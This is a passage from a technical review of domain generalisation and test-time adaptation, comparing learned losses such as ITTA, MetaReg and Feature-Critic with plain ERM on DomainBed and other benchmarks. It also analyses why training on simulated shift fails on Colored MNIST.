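| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-10-C | 29.54 | 13.07 | 12.51 | same |
| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-100-C | 62.26 | 41.15 | 36.10 | same |
| Cross-entropy | ImageNet-C | 61.89 | 45.82 | 45.36 | same |
| PolyLoss | CIFAR-10-C | 30.22 | 13.46 | 12.23 | 12.08 |
| PolyLoss | CIFAR-100-C | 63.91 | 40.12 | 38.23 | 36.83 |
| PolyLoss | ImageNet-C | 62.18 | 46.10 | 45.50 | 44.01 |
| Squared error | CIFAR-100-C | 68.79 | 43.55 | 43.21 | 43.39 |

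Part of the large drop in error from the first column to the others comes from taking normalisation statistics from the target batches, which every adapted network also did. The comparison includes no network that did only this, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the loss.

Tuning the temperature matters more than most changes to the loss. On CIFAR-100-C with a cross-entropy classifier, it cuts the error by five points. Two newer losses had beaten plain entropy there, with errors of 38.52% and 39.80%, but neither did once Goyal and colleagues tuned the temperature for all three. The tuning used labelled images from the four validation corruptions, so a user without such images has to guess the temperature.

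For PolyLoss classifiers, the conjugate loss beat tuned entropy by 0.15 to 1.5 points. With squared error on CIFAR-100-C, tuned entropy was slightly ahead, but the gap was about as large as the variation between runs. The largest gain over entropy came on VisDA-C, where a PolyLoss classifier trained on synthetic images had to adapt to real ones. Error was 38.42% with the conjugate loss and 44.11% with untuned entropy.

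None of these losses rules out collapse, where the network gives the same output for every image. Goyal and colleagues' learned loss scores each image from its own logits, as entropy does, so a network can minimise the total by giving the best-scoring output every time. ARM's learned loss has the same weakness. Avoiding it would require a loss that compares the images in a batch, which Goyal and colleagues suggest as an extension.

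### Learning a consistency loss

A different approach is to keep training the network after deployment on an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. However, this task can conflict with classification. A training update that makes rotation easier to predict may also make horses and dogs harder to tell apart, and there is no way to detect this without labels.

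Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, learn a task that is meant to agree with classification. Their method, ITTA, computes an image's features $z$ and a second version $z'$ with altered style statistics, made with MixStyle. A fixed consistency loss would penalise the distance between the two. ITTA first passes the difference through a small learned function:

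$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}=\lVert f_w(z-z')\rVert$$

The function $f_w$ stacks ten layers, each of which multiplies every feature's difference by a learned weight, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. It can ignore a change in one feature and penalise the same change in another.

To fit $w$, Chen and colleagues compute two gradients for the extractor's weights, one from cross-entropy and one from the consistency loss. They standardise both and adjust $w$ to reduce the distance between them:

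$$\min_w\ \lVert\hat g_{\mathrm{main}}-\hat g_{\mathrm{cons}}\rVert$$

Unlike Feature-Critic, ITTA computes both gradients on the same source images, so it does not simulate a distribution shift or test whether the gradients still agree on new data.

After training, ITTA inserts small new layers after each of ResNet-18's four blocks. For each target batch, it updates only these layers with one step on the consistency loss and then predicts. This adds another gap between training and adaptation, because the loss was trained to agree with cross-entropy on the extractor's weights, not on the new layers. Even so, updating the new layers worked best, with 83.8% accuracy on PACS. With the same learned loss, updating the whole extractor gave 83.0%, and updating only the batch-norm weights gave 82.4%, slightly worse than no adaptation.

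The next table compares test-time tasks on PACS. All four adapted networks update the new layers.

| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with MixStyle, no adaptation | 79.9 | 75.4 | 94.4 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| Entropy | 79.9 | 77.3 | 94.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Predicting rotation | 81.1 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| Fixed consistency loss | 83.1 | 74.6 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
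| Learned loss, training only | 83.3 | 76.0 | 94.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Learned loss, training and test | 84.7 | 78.0 | 94.5 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

ITTA beats the baseline by 2.4 points, but 1.4 of these come from using the learned loss during training. The test-time step adds the other 1.0 point, the same gain that entropy minimisation gives the baseline. The learned loss may therefore improve training without being better than entropy minimisation for adaptation. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by applying entropy minimisation to the network trained with the learned loss, but they do not report that comparison.

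A second experiment, which altered the features in a different way, supports their warning about fixed tasks. Adapting on the fixed consistency loss lowered accuracy on cartoons, photographs and sketches by 0.5 to 1.3 points and raised it only on paintings. The learned loss raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 80.8%, though it lowered accuracy on sketches by about a point.

ITTA averaged 60.2% accuracy over five DomainBed datasets with ResNet-18, compared with 58.1% for ERM and 59.7% for the best other method. Most of the other methods did not use the target images. Chen and colleagues count ITTA as the best on three datasets, but it ties with Fish on VLCS and with another method on TerraIncognita. On DomainNet it scored 34.9%, slightly below ERM's 35.3%. Chen and colleagues also reran Feature-Critic on PACS, where it averaged 80.0%, barely above ERM's 79.8%.

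Adaptation slows each prediction. Chen and colleagues measured 21 milliseconds per image with ITTA and 4 without it. Further gradient steps took more time and did not noticeably improve accuracy.

### Newer methods and the comparison with entropy

Entropy minimisation is now the dominant choice, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, and much recent work tries to stabilise it. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists one such attempt to prevent collapse, a 2025 loss that compares masked images.

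Some newer methods learn part of the test-time procedure. *PointMAC* (2025), which fills in missing parts of three-dimensional shapes, has two auxiliary tasks: reconstructing hidden points and removing artefacts. It learns how to weight these tasks so that gradient steps on their losses also improve the completed shape. Entropy minimisation does not directly apply here because the output is a set of points, not class probabilities. Learned auxiliary losses may be most useful in such cases, where no simple alternative exists.

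*MetaTPT* (2025) adapts image-text models by tuning their prompts, the inputs that describe the classes, while also learning how to alter the test images. It outperformed existing methods on two benchmarks, but because it learns the alterations as well as the prompts, its gains do not show whether a learned loss would beat entropy. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) trains a transformer on simulated shifts to generate the normalisation and classifier weights for a new domain from its unlabelled images, so it needs no test-time loss.

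Direct comparisons of meta-learned adaptation with entropy minimisation have found differences that are small or depend on tuning. Meta Test-Time Training, which uses MAML to prepare a network for a fixed self-supervised loss, scored 82.6% on PACS in Chen and colleagues' experiments, against 82.3% for Tent, which minimises entropy. But *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2022) found that simple self-learning methods outperformed both Meta Test-Time Training and the original Tent. These methods included variants of entropy minimisation and training on the network's own predicted labels.

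## Do the gains hold under controlled comparison and with stronger pretrained networks?

Most of the gains reported for MLDG, MetaReg and Feature-Critic are between one and three points of accuracy. The accuracies these papers report for plain pooled training on the same images differ by more than that. A fair comparison requires the same network, data and amount of tuning for every method, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to provide. Its first release covered seven datasets and nine methods, of which only MLDG trains on simulated shift.

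### The rules of DomainBed

For each method and each held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of an auxiliary loss, and trains a network with each. It trains on 80% of the images in each source domain and uses the other 20% to choose among the networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Their error bars therefore include random variation from both the search and the training.

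Equal search budgets matter because a longer search can produce a higher score even when the method is no better. Suppose the settings make no real difference, and target accuracy varies normally between runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 5 runs will be about 1.2 points above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 100 about 2.5. A researcher who tried 100 versions of a new method and 5 of the baseline, and reported the best target score of each, would find a gain of about 1.3 points even though the two methods perform equally well.

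The inflation comes from choosing by target accuracy, which a real user can't do. DomainBed therefore reports results under three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the held-back images from all the source domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** leaves out each source domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. It then retrains on all the sources.
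- **Oracle selection** picks the network that does best on held-back target images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods. They limit it to one look at the target per trial, after the last training step.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. MMD is a hand-designed loss that, like CORAL, aligns feature distributions.

| Selection rule | ERM | MLDG | Best method |
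|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers, for example by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. This comparison is less informative because much of the earlier work used ResNet-18, while DomainBed uses ResNet-50 with strong data augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same techniques.

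The model-selection rule mattered more than the method. Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 1.9 points, and its score on TerraIncognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. Comparing a new method tuned on the target with ERM tuned on the source could therefore show a gain of that size even if the method were no better than ERM.

Leave-one-domain-out selection makes the same assumption as learned losses, that a held-out source domain is a good stand-in for the target, but uses it to choose settings. It did worse than ordinary validation, by 3.2 points for ERM, though the gap shrinks to 0.8 points without Colored MNIST. The gap may be partly due to each trial network training on one domain fewer than the final network. A learned loss gets far more feedback from the held-out domains than a choice among 20 settings does, so this comparison doesn't test one directly. Still, a held-out domain was no better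 a guide to the target than more images from the training domains.

### MLDG against ERM

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) reports a later set of DomainBed scores, with error bars for each of five datasets, under training-domain validation. Its ERM scores are the same ones that Gao compared with ITL.

| Dataset | ERM | MLDG | Gap | Twice the gap's standard error |
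|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | +1.6 | 4.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 63.3 | 63.6 | +0.3 | 1.0 |

MLDG is ahead on three datasets and behind on two. Its lead in the average depends on TerraIncognita, where both scores are uncertain, and it is very slightly behind over the other four datasets. MLDG's inventors reported a gain of nearly three points on PACS with AlexNet, but with ResNet-50 it is slightly behind on that dataset.

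### How large must a gain be?

The last column of the table answers this for a comparison with three repeats. If two scores have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, their difference has the standard error

$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

and a gap of less than about twice this value could easily be chance. By this measure, a new method needs to beat ERM by about one point on the five-dataset average, two points on PACS and four on TerraIncognita. On DomainNet, 0.3 points is just enough. These thresholds are lenient, because three repeats give only a rough estimate of the standard error, and a strict test would multiply it by about 2.8 instead of 2. To tell whether MLDG's lead of 0.3 points in the average is real, one would need roughly 30 repeats.

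Repeats within one laboratory also do not capture the differences between laboratories. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists ResNet-50 scores for ERM from prior work, while Chen and Seghouane (2026) retrained the baseline themselves for *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*. With the two sets of DomainBed scores, these make four measurements of the same baseline.

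| ERM scores listed by | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 69.5 |
| Eastwood and colleagues | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| Teterwak and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 69.2 |
| Chen and Seghouane | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |

The reported ERM scores differ by up to 3.0 points on a single dataset and by 0.8 points on average. Some of this difference comes from settings, such as Chen and Seghouane's use of label smoothing for every method. Comparing a new method with an ERM score copied from an older paper adds this uncertainty to the result, and it is enough to reverse MLDG's result. On the five datasets that include DomainNet, Teterwak and colleagues list ERM at 64.2%, 0.6 points above MLDG.

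The gains stay small when one laboratory runs all the methods. Chen and Seghouane trained ERM and 12 published alternatives on these four datasets, and only two of the alternatives beat ERM's average, by 0.2 and 0.7 points. Their own two methods, which look for directions of variation shared by the source domains, beat it by 0.5 and 0.8 points.

#### What an average can hide

Eastwood and colleagues argue against comparing averages, because a hospital that buys a classifier cares how badly it might do there, not how it does across all hospitals. Their hand-designed loss, EQRM, estimates how error is distributed over the source domains and minimises the level that a chosen share of domains, such as 90%, should stay below.

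Testing this requires many target domains, so one experiment used animal photographs from 48 unseen cameras. With the share set to 90%, EQRM reduced the average loss from ERM's 1.31 to 0.98, and the loss at the 90th percentile of cameras from 2.73 to 1.81. On a dataset of molecules with more than 43,000 test domains, ERM had the lowest average loss, at 0.051, compared with 0.053 for EQRM with a 99% share. But the worst loss in any domain was 16.04 with ERM and 7.16 with EQRM.

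They conclude that averages probably hid the benefits of domain generalisation methods. That may overstate the benefits of the other methods. CORAL was only slightly better than ERM on the cameras, and IRM's loss there was lower at the 90th percentile but higher on average and in the worst case. The tables do not include MLDG or the learned losses. PACS has only four domains, too few for such a test.

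### MetaReg and Feature-Critic in other hands

MetaReg and Feature-Critic lack a comparison like MLDG's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite both papers but did not test the methods, and neither method appears in the main DomainBed tables of the three later papers. The closest substitute is the ITTA paper's rerun of Feature-Critic on PACS, in which Feature-Critic barely beat ERM. ITL has DomainBed scores, but most of its leads there are smaller than the thresholds above. Two independent groups have used the older methods on their own problems.

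#### Particle jets at unseen masses

At the Large Hadron Collider, a quark reaches the detector as a jet, a narrow spray of particles. *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers* (Dolan and Ore, 2021) trained networks to distinguish the jets of a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′ boson, from background jets. Nobody knows what mass a new particle would have. Data are plentiful at low masses, but new physics is more likely at high ones, so the paper treated each mass as a domain, trained on low masses and tested on higher ones. It used a million simulated jets for each of ten masses, from 150 to 600 GeV.

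Much of the shift occurs because heavier particles produce wider jets. A Z′ decays into two quarks separated by an angle of about $2m/p$, where $m$ is its mass and $p$ its momentum. At a momentum of 1,200 GeV, the angle is 0.25 for a mass of 150 GeV and 1.0 for 600 GeV, so the heavier particle's jet is four times as wide. A network trained only at 150 GeV did little better than guessing at 600 GeV.

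Dolan and Ore compared MetaReg and Feature-Critic with pooled training and three simple remedies. The first was an L1 penalty on the weights of the later layers. The second, planing, reweights the training jets so that the class cannot be inferred from mass alone. The third, zooming, rescales each jet so that its particles lie at an average distance of 0.1 from the leading one. They trained five networks for each method and divided each network's score at a given mass by the score of a network trained at that mass, so a ratio of 1 means the shift did not reduce performance.

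When trained on the two or three lowest masses without zooming, MetaReg and Feature-Critic did about as well as pooled training. The L1 penalty did far better at high masses but slightly worse at the training masses. With zooming, every method, including pooled training, stayed above 0.9 at all ten masses. The meta-learned methods did slightly better than pooled training in this setting, but only with two training masses. Dolan and Ore judged this gain small for the extra computation. They also ran MLDG, found no difference from pooled training, and left it out of their plots.

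Dolan and Ore searched over settings for the learned losses and kept those that scored best at 300 GeV, one of the test masses, so the comparison was not biased against these losses. They ran the search with zoomed jets, though, so other settings might have worked better without zooming.

MetaReg's learned penalty should be able to match a plain L1 penalty, so Dolan and Ore conclude from L1's success that MetaReg's training procedure did not find the best penalty. Balaji and colleagues had found that plain L1 did not help on PACS, but they set every coefficient to 1, while Dolan and Ore used 0.001. A fair comparison would require tuning the strength of the plain penalty. Dolan and Ore also had to pass MetaReg's penalty through a softplus, because training was unstable when the penalty could fall without limit.

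Zooming worked because physicists already knew how jets change with mass. Dolan and Ore acknowledge that such knowledge is often unavailable. In their experiments, the ordinary weight penalty was also a better choice than the learned loss without that knowledge, although this is where a learned loss ought to be most useful.

#### New classes in a new domain

In *Zero Shot Domain Generalization*, Maniyar, Joseph and colleagues (2020) set a harder task in which the target domain contains classes absent from training. They removed two classes from each dataset, or 20 from CIFAR-100, and trained on all domains except one. To classify an image of a new class, the network compares its features with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the class names. This requires training with a semantic loss that pulls each image's features towards the word vector of its class. The features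 of a truck image may then land near the vector for "car", which is closer to "truck" than to "cat".

The comparison between Feature-Critic and pooled training used five random seeds on PACS and on three datasets whose domains are rotations. The table shows results averaged over the held-out domains and the different choices of new classes.

| Dataset | Known classes, pooled | Known classes, Feature-Critic | New classes, pooled + semantic loss | New classes, Feature-Critic + semantic loss |
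|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| PACS | 74.7 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

On known classes without the semantic loss, which is ordinary domain generalisation, Feature-Critic is ahead on two datasets and behind on two. Only the 3.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 is large. The five training rotations of CIFAR-100 contain 250,000 images, five times the 50,000 original training images, so every rotation seems to use the same images. If the target rotation uses them too, this test has the same weakness as the older versions of Rotated MNIST.

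On new classes, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the semantic loss. Without it, pooled training and Feature-Critic were both close to guessing, which gives 50% with two classes and 5% with 20. On CIFAR-10, adding the semantic loss raised pooled training from 49.0% to 72.7%, and Feature-Critic added only another 0.6 points. Here a simple hand-written loss that supplied new information, the meanings of the class names, helped far more than a learned loss that had only the images and labels.

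### Are the features the limit?

Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, had already questioned whether MLDG and MetaReg needed their complicated training. They took an AlexNet trained on the pooled source domains of PACS, replaced the weights of its last layer with random ones, and froze them. This layer holds one vector per class, and the network chooses the class whose vector best matches the features. With these vectors fixed, training could change only the layers below, moving each class's features towards its random vector.

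| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 61.2 | 65.7 | 88.1 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Frozen random last layer | 60.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| MLDG | 66.2 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| MetaReg | 69.8 | 70.4 | 91.1 | 59.3 | 72.6 |

The frozen layer matched MLDG's average and beat both methods on sketches. Boulton and Hall argue that clever training can't make up for features that describe texture instead of shape. They point out that all the methods do far worse on art than on photographs.

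The experiment supports the first half of the title better than the second. It shows that a two-point gain is easy to get. But freezing the last layer changes how the features develop, so the experiment doesn't measure how good a method could be with the features held constant. The frozen network also started from weights already trained on PACS, so some of its gain may come from the extra training. The MLDG and MetaReg scores are copied from the original papers.

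Switching to a stronger pretrained network improves accuracy on PACS far more than the learned losses do. Pooled training scores about 68% with AlexNet, 79% with ResNet-18 and 86% with ResNet-50, and each increase is several times larger than any gain from MLDG, MetaReg or Feature-Critic. Chen and Seghouane saw the same pattern with newer networks. One of their methods averaged 69.2% with ResNet-50 and 77.2% with VMamba-B, a much larger network of a different design that they also trained for twice as many steps. Their main table has no ERM score for VMamba-B, so it's unclear whether their method still helps with that network.

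### A stronger baseline

ERM++, the method of Teterwak and colleagues, asks how far ordinary training can go. It keeps the plain cross-entropy loss on pooled source images and changes the procedure around it:

1. It trains until accuracy on held-back source images stops improving, instead of for a fixed number of steps. It then starts again and trains for the same length on all the source images, including those held back.
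2. It starts from better pretrained weights. For ResNet-50 these come from training on ImageNet with heavy augmentation.
3. It first trains the new classifier alone for a few hundred steps, so that large early gradients don't damage the pretrained features.
4. It averages the weights over the course of training, which keeps the final network closer to its starting point.

The table compares this with standard ERM. ViT-B is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For ERM++, it starts from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images.

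| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, ERM++ | ViT-B, ERM | ViT-B, ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 74.7 | 66.4 | 86.7 |
| PACS | 84.2 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 96.8 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 50.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 67.4 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 82.4 |
| Average | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.1 | 78.6 |

With ResNet-50, ERM++ gains 4.7 points, well above the one-point threshold, and beats the best earlier method in the comparison by 0.8. The 17.5-point gain with ViT-B overstates the procedure's contribution. Standard ERM does worse with ViT-B than with the smaller ResNet-50, so its fine-tuning probably damaged the pretrained features, and the starting weights may also differ.

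Other methods add less to ERM++, the stronger baseline, than to ERM. MIRO, an auxiliary loss that keeps the features informative about those of the pretrained network, adds 1.7 points to ERM but 0.5 to ERM++. DiWA, which averages the weights of separately trained networks, adds 3.8 points to ERM and 0.4 to ERM++. These methods and ERM++ apparently fix some of the same problems. The gains of a learned loss could shrink in the same way, particularly if the loss acts mainly as a regulariser, as ITL may. Training ERM++ with MetaReg, Feature-Critic or ITL would test this, but Teterwak and colleagues included none of the three.

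### Pretraining that already covers the target

Teterwak and colleagues explain their results by noting that the pretraining data can resemble the target more than the source domains do. For example, a network pretrained on photographs, fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs can do well just by keeping the ability it started with. Training longer on the sketches can make it worse. Most of the ERM++ changes prevent this forgetting, and so does MIRO.

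Pretraining changes what a leave-one-domain-out score measures. The definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen target, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the definition does not mention pretrained weights. DomainBed keeps the target images out of fine-tuning but does not check the pretraining data for them. With ImageNet weights, the problem mostly affects photographs. CLIP was trained to match images from the web with their captions, and those images include many paintings, cartoons and sketches as well as photographs. If researchers fine-tune CLIP on the other three PACS domains and test it on sketches, they are testing it on a kind of image it was already trained on during pretraining.

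*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much of CLIP's robustness depends on having seen similar kinds of images in training. The researchers sorted images from LAION, a very large web collection, into one set of natural images and another of renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They then trained CLIP from scratch on each set and on mixtures of the two. When CLIP was trained on only one set, its accuracy on the other kind of image fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. A very large set of photographs was not enough to teach CLIP to generalise to drawings, and most of its apparent robustness came from having drawings in the training data.

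Starting from a network pretrained on sketches makes training methods harder to compare, though it is the sensible choice for someone who only wants a good sketch classifier. A high score may mean that a method learned features that survive a shift, or only that it did little damage to pretrained features that already covered the target. The meta-loss used to train a learned loss is ambiguous in the same way. If the pretrained network already handles cartoons, holding them out mostly rewards a loss that preserves the network's existing features, and such a loss may be of little use on a domain that pretraining missed.

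TerraIncognita is perhaps less exposed to this than PACS, because dark, blurred camera-trap images are rarer on the web than cartoons. With DINOv2 weights and ERM++, accuracy is only 67.4% on TerraIncognita, compared with 96.8% on PACS.

### Domains that leave the shortcut working

A benchmark can also favour ERM through its choice of domains. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, the shape of a digit predicts its class with 75% accuracy in every domain. Colour is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training domains but only 10% accurate in the test domain. A classifier that relies on colour therefore averages 85% in training and 10% in testing, while one that relies on shape scores 75% in both. If colour were instead 85% accurate in the test domain, the colour classifier would score higher there too, and a method that had learned to ignore colour would look worse than ERM.

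On a benchmark of the second kind, source accuracy and target accuracy rise together, and ERM, which maximises source accuracy, is hard to beat. Such a benchmark contains no shift that makes the shortcut fail, so ERM's success there is not evidence that robust features are useless. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the results depend on which domains are included. It starts with a version of Colored MNIST in which colour correlates with the label in the same direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in a third. Networks did badly on the third. Adding another domain with the usual correlation left the worst accuracy far below the median, but adding one with the reversed correlation instead brought it much closer, because colour no longer predicted the label consistently in the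 training data.

When the shortcut does fail, methods designed for such shifts can beat ERM. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues report 27.9% for ERM and 71.4% for EQRM, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. But source data are also least useful for choosing a network under these shifts. With training-domain validation, all nine methods in DomainBed's first release scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three domains.

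DomainBed's finding therefore applies to shifts like those in its datasets, most of which change how images look but not how they relate to their labels. A fair test of a learned loss would include datasets where a feature that helps on the source domains hurts on the target domain, and it would choose settings without using the target domain.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Two recent benchmarks apply DomainBed's approach to other kinds of data. Neither includes MetaReg, Feature-Critic or ITL, but both test many alternatives to ERM under the same conditions.

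In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained networks to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested the networks on either an unseen dataset or a new position of the phone on the body. They combined 13 training objectives, including ERM, with five ways of initialising the network, four variants of its architecture and four base networks, running 410,400 experiments in total.

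No other objective was significantly better than ERM overall for either kind of shift, and several were significantly worse on unseen datasets. ERM++ came closest, with a non-significant gain of 0.8 points on unseen datasets. Across all the settings tested, Fish beat plain ERM in 46% of runs, and CORAL beat it in 41%. Changing the network helped more. A module that adapts the convolution filters to each input raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.4 points, which was significant.

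Combining methods improved accuracy further. ERM++ with this module gained 2.9 points on unseen datasets, and the two combined with self-supervised pretraining gained 4.9 points on new positions. Both figures are probably too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by target accuracy, and the best of 260 is likely to owe something to luck, even though they chose each combination's settings on source data. However, at least nine of the top ten combinations for each shift include the module, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

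Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods on action recognition, fault diagnosis in motors, and sentiment analysis. They gave every method the same number of trials and used source data to choose its settings. In the abstract, they describe the gains over ERM as only marginal.

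The results tables are more favourable than that. MOOSA, one of the nine methods, adds two hand-designed auxiliary tasks: predicting one kind of input from another and putting shuffled pieces back in order. It also balances the influence of the different inputs. The table compares its average accuracy with ERM's after training on several source domains.

| Task | Inputs | ERM | MOOSA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
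| Kitchen actions | Video, sound | 59.8 | 63.8 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen actions | Video, sound, motion | 63.0 | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Video, sound, motion | 67.9 | 70.2 | 2.3 |
| Motor faults | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 8.3 |
| Sentiment | Video, sound, text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 1.0 |

MOOSA also beat ERM on the remaining combinations of inputs for the two action datasets, so it was ahead in all ten comparisons. The tables give no error bars, and the gain on sentiment could easily be chance, but a lead in all ten is hard to dismiss. Dong and colleagues are right that no method is best everywhere. The method that did best on kitchen actions with video and sound came last on motor faults. But a method can beat ERM reliably without being the best everywhere, and MOOSA, which uses auxiliary losses, did so here. Such losses may have more information to use when different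 inputs record the same event than when the input is a single image.

Both benchmarks leave a lot of room for improvement. Networks trained directly on the target reached 99.9% on motor faults, more than 20 points above MOOSA. In activity recognition, much of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong network after training. When Napoli and Borin combined changes to the objective, initialisation and architecture, selecting networks on source data captured only 53% of the gain available from oracle selection on unseen datasets, and 26% on new phone positions.

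## When does training on simulated shift fail?

A held-out source domain can guide training only if the features that do well on it also do well on the target. Colored MNIST violates this condition. Shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain, while colour is 90% and 80% accurate in the two source domains but only 10% accurate in the target.

Suppose a method trains on the 90% domain and holds out the 80% one. A network that classifies by colour scores 80% on the held-out images, and one that classifies by shape scores 75%. If the two domains swap places, the scores are 90% and 75%, so held-out accuracy is higher for colour in both splits, even though colour fails on the target domain.

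The meta-loss is usually cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is. The table gives accuracy and cross-entropy for three idealised classifiers, whose probabilities exactly match the domains they were trained on.

| Features used | 80% domain held out | 90% domain held out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.56 |
| Colour | 80%, 0.54 | 90%, 0.36 | 10%, 1.72 |
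| Both | 80%, 0.45 | 90%, 0.31 | 10%, 1.38 |

A classifier that uses both colour and shape gets the lowest meta-loss on both splits. But it predicts from colour whenever the two conflict, so it gets 90% of the target images wrong.

Even a learned loss that solved the outer problem perfectly would therefore produce a network that relies on colour. Removing short-horizon bias or computing a more exact hypergradient would not help, because the objective is wrong. MLDG and Fish have the same problem. A step towards using colour lowers the error in both source domains, so the gradients from the two domains point the same way.

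### ITL on Colored MNIST

Gao tested ITL with each of the three domains as the target and learned a second loss on Colored MNIST itself. The ERM scores come from DomainBed.

| Colour agreement in target | Colour agreement in sources | ERM | ITL | Loss learned on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 71.7 ± 0.1 | 71.3 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 72.9 ± 0.2 | 73.4 ± 0.1 | 73.9 ± 0.5 |
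| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 11.3 ± 0.7 | 10.4 ± 0.7 |

The scores in the top two rows are close to 75%, the most a network can achieve from shape alone. In those tests, one source domain has the reversed colours, so colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time across the two source domains combined, and even a network trained with ERM learns to use shape. Only the bottom row tests whether a loss can stop a network from relying on a shortcut that works in every source domain. All three losses fail there, scoring far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

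Gao does not specify which domains the second loss was learned from. If the procedure was the same as for rotated digits, each domain, including the reversed one, took a turn as the held-out domain. The loss would then have been learned with direct feedback from the reversed domain, and the model trained with it still scored 10.4% there, probably because a loss of this form receives only predicted probabilities and labels and so cannot treat colour and shape differently. If the reversed domain was left out when the loss was learned, the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

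A feature critic could penalise the features that carry colour, but with these two source domains its meta-loss would rise if it did.

The sources do contain a clue, since colour is less reliable in one of them and shape is equally reliable in both. A colour classifier fitted to both sources has a cross-entropy of 0.34 in the 90% domain and 0.51 in the 80% domain, while a shape classifier has 0.56 in each. Minimising the worse of the two errors would still select colour, because 0.51 is less than 0.56. Training would select shape only if the objective extrapolated to allow for a new domain where colour is even less reliable.

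EQRM and IRM favour features that are equally reliable across domains. Both did far better than ERM on the reversed domain, though IRM did so only when tuned on the target domain. MetaReg, Feature-Critic and ITL all reward low error on held-out domains, but not constant error across them. An outer problem that rewarded both might avoid this failure.

### New styles and changed correlations

Colored MNIST and PACS contain different kinds of shift, both defined in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). In diversity shift, test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In correlation shift, a misleading correlation in the training data weakens or reverses. The sketches in PACS are mostly a diversity shift, and the reversed colours in Colored MNIST are a correlation shift.

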